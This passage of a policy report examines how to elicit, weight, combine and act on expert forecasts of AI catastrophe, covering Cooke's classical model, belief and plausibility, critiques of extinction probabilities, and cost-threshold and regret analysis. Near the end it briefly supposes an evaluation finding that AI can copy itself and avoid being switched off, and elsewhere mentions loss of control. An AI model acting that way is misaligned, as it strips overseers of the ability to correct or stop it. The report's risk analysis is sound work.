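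Experts first answer calibration questions from their own field, which the analyst can check now or soon. For each quantity, an expert gives a low figure that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high figure that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the low figure, nine between it and the median, nine between the median and the high figure, and one above the high figure.

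The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a pattern at least as far from the expected one. Three invented experts show how steeply it falls:

| Expert | Below low figure | Low figure to median | Median to high figure | Above high figure | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Somewhat overconfident | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
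| Very overconfident | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.000001 |

A second score, informativeness, is higher for experts who give narrow ranges, so that experts can't do well by giving uselessly wide ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, drops anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and takes the weighted mean of the remaining distributions. If the somewhat overconfident expert has an informativeness score of 2 and the well-calibrated one has a score of 1, their weights are in the ratio 0.2 to 1, so the well-calibrated expert gets five-sixths of the weight.

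*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies. Performance-weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in all but one, but this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises earlier comparisons for reusing questions this way, and for judging forecasts by the scores that the weighting method is designed to raise.

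It is fairer to set the weights with some of the questions and judge the forecasts on the rest. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights, the weighted forecasts did better than equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies, and the weighted forecasts did better in 42. On the remaining questions, the weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones (0.43 compared with 0.54, where a perfect forecaster would average 0.5) but considerably more informative.

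Other researchers have found weaker evidence for weighting. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, predicted it from the others, and found that weighting did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng first found a significant advantage for weighting, but with more studies they found none.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and their pooled forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as credible, so the pooled forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. Their point is fair, though Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both favourable reviews. They also cite a result by Eggstaff and colleagues that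 doesn't depend on the method's own scores. In 74% of 75 million test predictions, the weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one.

Another weakness is the small number of questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten questions, a typical number, are too few to tell whether someone is well calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

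### Calibration questions for AI catastrophe

The classical model works best when the calibration questions resemble the real ones. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) tested experts on past changes in food prices, then collected their forecasts of future ones. There are no past AI catastrophes to ask about, so an analyst would have to test experts on something else.

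New benchmark scores appear every month, so they are an obvious source of questions for testing forecasters' calibration. But the scores tend to rise together, so 20 benchmark questions provide much less information than 20 unrelated ones. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, measured this loss of information in three studies of subjects such as terrorism and oil markets. The studies' 18 to 21 calibration questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions provides more information than about 15 independent ones. In simulations where the questions were related, a test that should wrongly reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them.

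Questions about steps towards a disaster would be closer to the subject. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts saw the hardest hacking task that a hypothetical language model could solve, then estimated the chance that a criminal group with access to the model would successfully develop and deploy malware. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) goes further and uses a separate expert estimate for each quantity in a risk model. Some of these quantities, such as how often attacks succeed, could be measured within a year or two and used to score the experts.

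Even a good set of such questions would leave out the most disputed step, from serious but ordinary harm to the deaths of a large share of humanity. Forecasters' short-run accuracy in XPT also had no detectable link with their estimates of long-run risk. Performance weights are therefore easier to defend for forecasts of next year's AI capabilities than for forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100. They can also change the result a great deal. With equal weights, the mean of the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% is 10%. It would fall to 3.4% if the sceptics earned five-sixths of the weight, and rise to 17% if the concerned group did.

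### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Every method described so far takes one probability or distribution from each forecaster. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief published in May by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking forecasters for more. A single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and Lohn argues that ignorance accounts for most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe.

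In Lohn's example, you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four faces could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the unseen faces are like the seen ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. If you assume that each unseen face is as likely as not to have a star, the probability is 5/12, or about 42%. Neither assumption changes the belief or the plausibility.

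An expert's view then becomes three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out.

Very different views can produce the same probability. An expert who assigns 0.25 for catastrophe, 0.75 against and nothing to ignorance gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. So does an expert who assigns 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 to ignorance, and so admits to knowing almost nothing. Lohn shows that even the 2023 camps, whose initial medians were 0.1% and 25%, could in principle have had the same belief in catastrophe and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it. We can't tell, because nobody asked them,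 but their different base rates suggest that their beliefs differed as well.

Lohn shows how such views combine using the example of two independent experts, one 15% certain of a catastrophe and the other 20% certain. The combined figure depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remainder is all ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, so its plausibility is 1. The combined evidence fails to support a catastrophe only if both experts' evidence is uninformative, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The combined belief in a catastrophe is therefore 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

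If the remainder is all certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other:

- both support a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead:

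| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Dempster's rule combines expert probabilities of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. In this case, the rule gives the same answer as assuming that each expert started at 50% and moved down because of independent evidence. If both had started at 1% instead, their evidence would point strongly towards a catastrophe, and combining it would give about 81%. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which for two plain probabilities is the geometric mean of odds and gives about 17%.

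Lohn acknowledges that the rules give very different results, which is an important shortcoming, and that some of the results are paradoxical. For example, suppose one expert is 99% sure that the next global disaster will be a war, another is 99% sure that it will be a cyberattack, and each gives the remaining 1% to a pandemic. A pandemic is certain under Dempster's rule, because it is the only possibility that both experts allow. Lohn also warns that belief and plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on something unknowable. They may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. Their main purpose is to make risks easier to think about and explain.

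Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, object that decisions still need a probability. For example, a safety programme might be worth its cost only if the chance of a catastrophe is above 10%. A belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32 lie on either side of that threshold, but an official who has to decide whether to fund the programme must still act as if the probability were either above or below 10%.

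This objection works against replacing probabilities, but Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for them and to add two questions, about how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, agrees that it offers a rich language for describing evidence. Even if nobody combines the extra answers, they could show whether two forecasters disagree about the evidence or about what to assume where there isn't any.

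### What to publish beside a pooled figure

Readers can't recover individual forecasts from an average, so anyone who publishes a pooled figure should also publish the full distribution of answers. A chart of every answer would make it easy to see whether the forecasts form two clusters or a few outliers dominate the average. For very small probabilities, the chart needs a logarithmic scale, with zeros marked separately.

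A confidence interval around the average doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. Grace and colleagues note that theirs narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people took part, not because respondents' forecasts had converged. Adamczewski instead shades the area that contains the middle half of the individual curves. For the combined forecast, this area runs from 1% to 60% in 2048, when the pooled probability is 20%. An area containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the entire chart.

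The publisher should also name the pooling rule, explain any weights and any adjustments to extreme answers, and give the result under at least one other rule. For the 2023 project, a short version might read: "The median sceptic said 0.12% and the median concerned participant said 20%. The mean of these two figures is 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 1.7%." An official who would make the same decision at 1.7% and at 10% doesn't need to settle which rule is better.

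## When a forecast is too unreliable to use, and how to decide without one

### The case against using extinction probabilities in policy

Pooling forecasts helps only if they contain useful information. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction caused by AI don't. They don't object to researchers making such forecasts, but they think governments shouldn't rely on them.

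Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For the risk that AI causes human extinction, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

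A well-tested model can take the place of a reference class. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. They can then use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a catastrophe. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how governments respond, and no accepted model covers either. Some researchers use the computing power of the human brain to estimate how much AGI would need, but this method rests on much weaker assumptions and doesn't address loss of control.

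Without a reference class or a model, a forecaster can offer only personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't show that someone is skilled at judging rare events. They imagine two forecasters. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. By their calculation, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before there was a 95% chance that the first had the better Brier score.

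That figure assumes that Flora and Gus answer different questions, so averaging out their luck on ordinary ones takes a huge sample. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Flora's forecasts would imply that about four of those 800 events will happen, and Gus's about eight. Overestimates of rare events are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, provided that enough similar events exist. There aren't enough events similar to AI extinction, so the missing reference class is the more serious problem.

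Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the undetected errors make the risk seem too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it. They acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. A government that bans the open release of AI models owes the people and companies who lose out an explanation, which a panel's median forecast doesn't provide.

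They do see a role for forecasts of nearer milestones, such as economic effects. For extinction, they recommend policies that suit many different levels of risk and would help even if the risk were negligible.

### Replies to the argument

Scott Alexander had already defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). An engineer who calls a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely" leaves listeners to guess whether that means 5% or something far smaller. He adds that a probability needn't show how much the speaker knows. Someone can give heads a 50% chance both on a fair coin and on one biased in an unknown direction. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they object that a government has to justify its decisions, and how much knowledge a probability is based on matters to that justification.

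A government can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them. If a ministry turns down a $1 billion programme that would certainly prevent a $100 billion loss, it is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a claim about probabilities. Hickman (2024) applies the same reasoning to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* and asks how much the risk would increase. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers commented that if the forecasts are too unreliable to support restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions would do harm.

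Numbers are also easier to criticise than words, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. A sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If that attack happened, the sceptic would raise the existential risk estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers contradict each other, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times what the sceptic stated. If the sceptic had said only that the risk was tiny and that such an attack would be worrying, nobody could have found the mistake.

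These replies show that a decision-maker needs some probability, at least implicitly, but not that a panel's median is a good one to use. The ministry could reject the panel's figure, choose its own and publish its reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They added that the costs and benefits of each policy are as uncertain as the risk, and that even their direction may be unknown. They called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They did not consider nuclear war speculative in this sense.

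AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published later that year, rejects the distinction. Forecasts of nuclear war also lack a firm basis. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast but thinks the difference is one of degree.

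The AI Futures Project also recalls the debate about COVID-19 in early March 2020. Some people extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. Others thought this required too many unproven assumptions, and that the world rarely changes so fast. This example was chosen with hindsight, and the project also mentions a scare that came to nothing, over Halley's Comet in 1910. It draws a narrower and more convincing conclusion that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were sure of being safe.

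Another reader of the original essay raised a problem that affects both sides. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will strike if nobody tries to deflect it, and an official can compare that with the chance if somebody does. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that works. A forecaster who gives a 3% chance may already be assuming the precautions that an official is deciding whether to fund, in which case the low figure is no reason to cancel them.

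### Lessons from other kinds of expert judgment

Risk analysts have used expert probabilities for decades, and some have written rules for when to ask for them. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, points out that on some topics no experts can make informed predictions. Morgan also warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to research, since it makes sense only when the best available research is not enough for a decision that can't wait. Decisions about AI often can't wait, but it is much less clear that anyone knows enough to predict extinction.

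Elicitation has worked best where experts could keep learning from events. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that performance-weighted expert judgment was a key part of decision-making during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which they date from 1995 to 2018. Such a long eruption gives volcanologists many chances to compare their expectations with what the volcano does.

Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, is closer to the AI case because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers ask climate scientists for probabilities because the scientists know about flaws in the climate models that the models' results don't reflect. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* (Millner, Calel and colleagues, 2012) used a choice experiment to test whether probabilities can describe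 what these scientists believe.

Suppose a scientist would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on climate sensitivity being above 3°C, and would also rather bet on the red ball than on sensitivity being 3°C or less. Each choice suggests that the scientist gives that climate outcome a probability below 50%, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%, so no probability fits both choices. The scientist is avoiding bets whose odds are unclear. Millner and colleagues found that some climate scientists made choices that no set of probabilities could explain, and they expected the problem to be worse for less well understood quantities. An AI researcher who answers "5%" for extinction may likewise be giving a number because the form requires one.

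The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deals with this by rating the evidence for a finding separately from the finding's probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines likelihood as a probability, so "likely" means at least 66%. Confidence is rated from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. For example, the panel's 2013 report said with high confidence that climate sensitivity is likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. It called a value above 6°C very unlikely, but with only medium confidence.

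The guidance also covers when to leave out a probability. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report that instead. They shouldn't use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Under these rules, a finding about human extinction from AI would probably read "limited evidence, low agreement", with no number.

Declining to give a number has its own problems. *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* (2016) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change decided, without a traceable procedure, that models of Antarctica were too uncertain to use for estimating how much ice the continent would lose this century. The panel's 2013 report did give figures because the models had improved, but the figures still relied on the informal judgment of a few people. A government that refuses to use a forecast should therefore explain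 what evidence would persuade it to use one.

The comparison with climate science has limits. Climate scientists have measurements of past temperatures and a physical theory that nobody seriously disputes, while researchers have no such theory of how advanced AI will behave. Unlike climate sensitivity, the date of AGI depends on people's decisions about investment and regulation, which may respond to the forecasts. The top of the IPCC's likely range for sensitivity in 2013 was three times the bottom, whereas the median forecasts of the two camps in the 2023 project on AI risk ended about 170-fold apart. The IPCC's procedure would also be too slow, because its major reports come out years apart and AI forecasts can become outdated within weeks.

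### Six tests for a forecast

Policymakers often use expert estimates as if they were data. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, William Sutherland and Mark Burgman argue that they should therefore check those estimates as carefully as they would check data. For AI forecasts, six tests cover the main weaknesses:

- The event has a clear definition, so that people looking back would agree on whether it happened.
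- The answer stays about the same when the wording changes but the event does not.
- Related answers are coherent. For example, nobody gives a specific disaster a higher probability than the broader category it belongs to.
- The forecasters have a good record on similar resolved questions.
- The forecasters have reasons of their own and aren't mainly repeating one another's numbers.
- Successive revisions don't all run in the same direction, which would suggest that the forecasters are reacting too slowly to evidence.

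The table applies them to three forecasts: that generative AI will assist 18% of US working hours in 2030, that AGI will arrive around the middle of the century, and that AI has a 0.38% or 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100.

| Test | Working hours in 2030 | Date of AGI | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | Mostly, but estimates for late 2024 range from 1.6% to 6.6% | No, and LEAP relies on a panel's verdict | Yes, though people might dispute AI's role |
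| Stable wording | Unknown | No, format and wording move the date by decades | Roughly, among researchers; not at all among the public |
| Coherence | No known contradiction | No, the date for every occupation is 69 years after the date for every task | Doubtful, since losing control of AI got a higher median than AI advances in general |
| Record | Short and mixed | Only on benchmarks and other milestones | None |
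| Independent reasons | Partly, since usage surveys provide a starting point | Partly, since many forecasters follow the same trends | Doubtful, since XPT's participants saw earlier estimates |
| Revisions | Too few to judge | Mostly towards earlier dates | Too few to judge |

A forecast can be usable without passing every test, but it shouldn't be judged by how many it passes. Extinction is more clearly defined than AGI, but that helps little when no similar question has ever resolved. The coherence test is weaker for a group than for one person, because different researchers answered the different versions of the extinction question.

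The working-hours forecast is good enough for planning if the planner allows for a wide range and checks it against new surveys each year. Its main weakness is that its starting point is uncertain.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are too unstable to serve as a deadline, but the direction they have moved is informative. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates. In the researcher surveys, the forecast date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116 in one year. A planner can reasonably conclude that AGI within 15 years is worth preparing for, but not that 2047 is a better guess than 2040.

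The extinction forecasts do worst on the tests that matter most for a rare event. They may also become less independent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect later forecasters to anchor on XPT's published medians, especially if a future tournament again rewards people for predicting one another's answers. The forecasts could then converge without any new evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise IPCC authors to write down their own assessments before any group discussion. This would help a little, but people would still remember the numbers they had already read.

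### Biased numbers and uninformative numbers

A forecast can be consistently wrong and still be useful, because its users can correct for the error, just as the owner of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy can subtract two kilograms. A forecast can also be like a scale that displays a random number, which no correction can make useful.

The working-hours forecast is more like the first scale. LEAP later roughly doubled the baseline its panelists had read, so their 18% may need doubling too, or it may be right as it stands. The planner doesn't know which, but knows the likely cause of any error and roughly how large it could be.

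The public's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000 when XPT's organisers changed the answer format and added examples. We can't correct the original estimate by dividing it by that factor, because we have no evidence that the lower one is closer to the truth.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask how the forecast would differ if the true risk were different. Suppose a panel's members reason mostly from general views about technology, and would report a median of about 3% whether the true risk was 0.1% or 30%. The report is equally likely in both cases, so it should not change a reader's odds between them. If the panel were twice as likely to report 3% when the risk was 30%, the reader's odds that the risk is 30% rather than 0.1% should double.

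Nobody knows how strongly the panels' answers about extinction by 2100 depend on the true risk. Experts understand AI systems, so their views probably contain some information, but the evidence from debates and resolved questions suggests that it isn't much. An uninformative forecast is no reason to think the risk is low. Someone who dismisses the experts' 3% should return to whatever they believed before reading it, which may have been higher or lower.

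### When the disagreement doesn't affect the decision

An official often doesn't need to know whose forecast is right. Suppose a programme costs c and would prevent a catastrophe that causes a loss L. Without the programme, the expected loss is the probability p multiplied by L. The programme is worth funding when pL is greater than c, or:

p > c/L

The official from the start of the report faces forecasts of 2% and 12%, which are close to XPT's medians for an AI catastrophe. Suppose the loss would be 100 units. A programme that costs 1 unit has a threshold of 1%, which both forecasts exceed, so the official can fund it without resolving the disagreement. A programme that costs 5 units has a threshold of 5%, so the official should fund it if the specialists' 12% is right and reject it if the generalists' 2% is right.

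This assumes that the programme works completely. If it removes only a fraction e of the risk, the threshold rises to c/(eL):

| Cost | Share of the risk removed | Threshold | Decision at 2% | Decision at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 1% | Fund | Fund |
| 5 | All | 5% | Reject | Fund |
| 1 | A quarter | 4% | Reject | Fund |
| 1 | A twentieth | 20% | Reject | Reject |

Whether a cheap programme is clearly worthwhile, disputed or clearly wasteful therefore depends on how well it works. A programme that would increase the risk can't be justified, however likely a catastrophe is, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on access to AI might do this.

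With realistic losses, a programme's effectiveness can matter more than the forecast. An AI catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people. If a government values each life at $1 million, the loss is $800 trillion, and a fully effective programme costing $1 billion would be worth funding at a risk of about 1 in 800,000. No real programme would be fully effective. If a programme removed one ten-thousandth of the risk, the threshold would be 1.25%, just below the generalists' forecast. A government can't learn that fraction from a forecast of catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point when they recommend asking forecasters how the risk would change under different policies.

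An even larger L causes a different problem. Some philosophers count all the people who might ever live as part of the loss from extinction, which makes c/L almost zero. Richard Yetter-Chappell, quoted in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. But if the threshold is one in a trillion, no forecaster can judge whether the true risk is above it. Almost any programme against almost any conceivable threat would pass, so the rule no longer helps an official choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

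### Choosing when the forecasts support different decisions

When the threshold lies between the forecasts, the official can ask an easier question than which group is right. For the fully effective programme that costs 5 units, the threshold is 5%. If the specialists have a probability w of being right, and the generalists are right otherwise, the overall risk is 2% + 10% × w, which is above 5% when w is more than 30%. The official therefore only has to judge whether the specialists have more than a 30% chance of being right.

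If even that is too hard, one option is to look for measures that do reasonably well whichever forecast is correct. Suppose the official could also choose a modest programme that costs 0.4 units and removes 40% of the risk. The table shows the total expected cost of each choice, which is the price of the programme plus the expected loss that remains:

| Choice | If the risk is 2% | If the risk is 12% | Largest regret |
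|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| Modest programme | 1.6 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| Full programme | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Regret is the extra cost compared with the best choice for that level of risk. At 12%, for example, the modest programme costs 7.6 and the full one costs 5, so the modest one has a regret of 2.6. The modest programme has the smallest worst-case regret of the three, and the official can work this out without weighting either forecast.

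Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to choose this kind of measure, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and rules that require companies to report harmful incidents. The AI Futures Project supports several of the same measures, although it expects a far more dangerous technology. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids. They admit that governments have underinvested in such measures, partly because so many agencies have to work together.

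Whether some measures help depends on which forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour the open release of AI models because it spreads defensive tools widely, but they accept that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Choosing measures only because everyone likes them is also dangerous. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay made this point, asking that policies also be good on balance if the risk turns out to be high. In the example, the modest programme leaves a 7.2% chance of catastrophe if the specialists are right.

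Another option is to decide now how to respond if certain things happen. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans that assume slow progress once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger may be close. A two-week project takes about 80 working hours, and METR estimated in November 2026 that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, though with a success rate of only 50%. AI companies hold the information needed to tell whether the second trigger has been met, so a government would need a way to obtain it.

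Triggers can get support from people who will never agree about the risk. In the 2023 project, a typical sceptic would barely have changed their forecast if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid being switched off. That person could still agree in advance that such a finding should lead to stricter security at AI companies. But a trigger helps only if there is time to respond. If a new law takes two years to pass and the danger arrives one year after the trigger, the government has to draft the law and hire staff before the trigger occurs.

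The official can also pay for information. Suppose, in the same example, that the only choices are the full programme and no programme, and that each forecast has an even chance of being right. The average risk is 7%, so the official should fund the programme at a cost of 5. If research could first reveal which forecast was right, the official would skip the programme half the time, with an expected loss of 2, and fund it the other half, at a cost of 5, for an average of 3.5. Perfect information would therefore be worth 1.5 units, almost a third of the programme's cost.

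Imperfect information is worth much less than perfect information. A study that identifies the right forecast 90% of the time is worth 1 unit, and one that does so only 70% of the time is worth nothing. Even if the 70% study favoured the generalists, the specialists would still have a 30% chance of being right, and the risk would be exactly 5%. At that risk, rejecting the programme would save nothing.

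Research on the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is unlikely to be decisive soon, since answering the best question the 2023 participants found would close only about a twentieth of their disagreement. Studies of narrower questions may be a better use of the money. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that little is known about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. Researchers could investigate that within a year or two, and the results would help an official estimate how much of the risk a particular defence removes.
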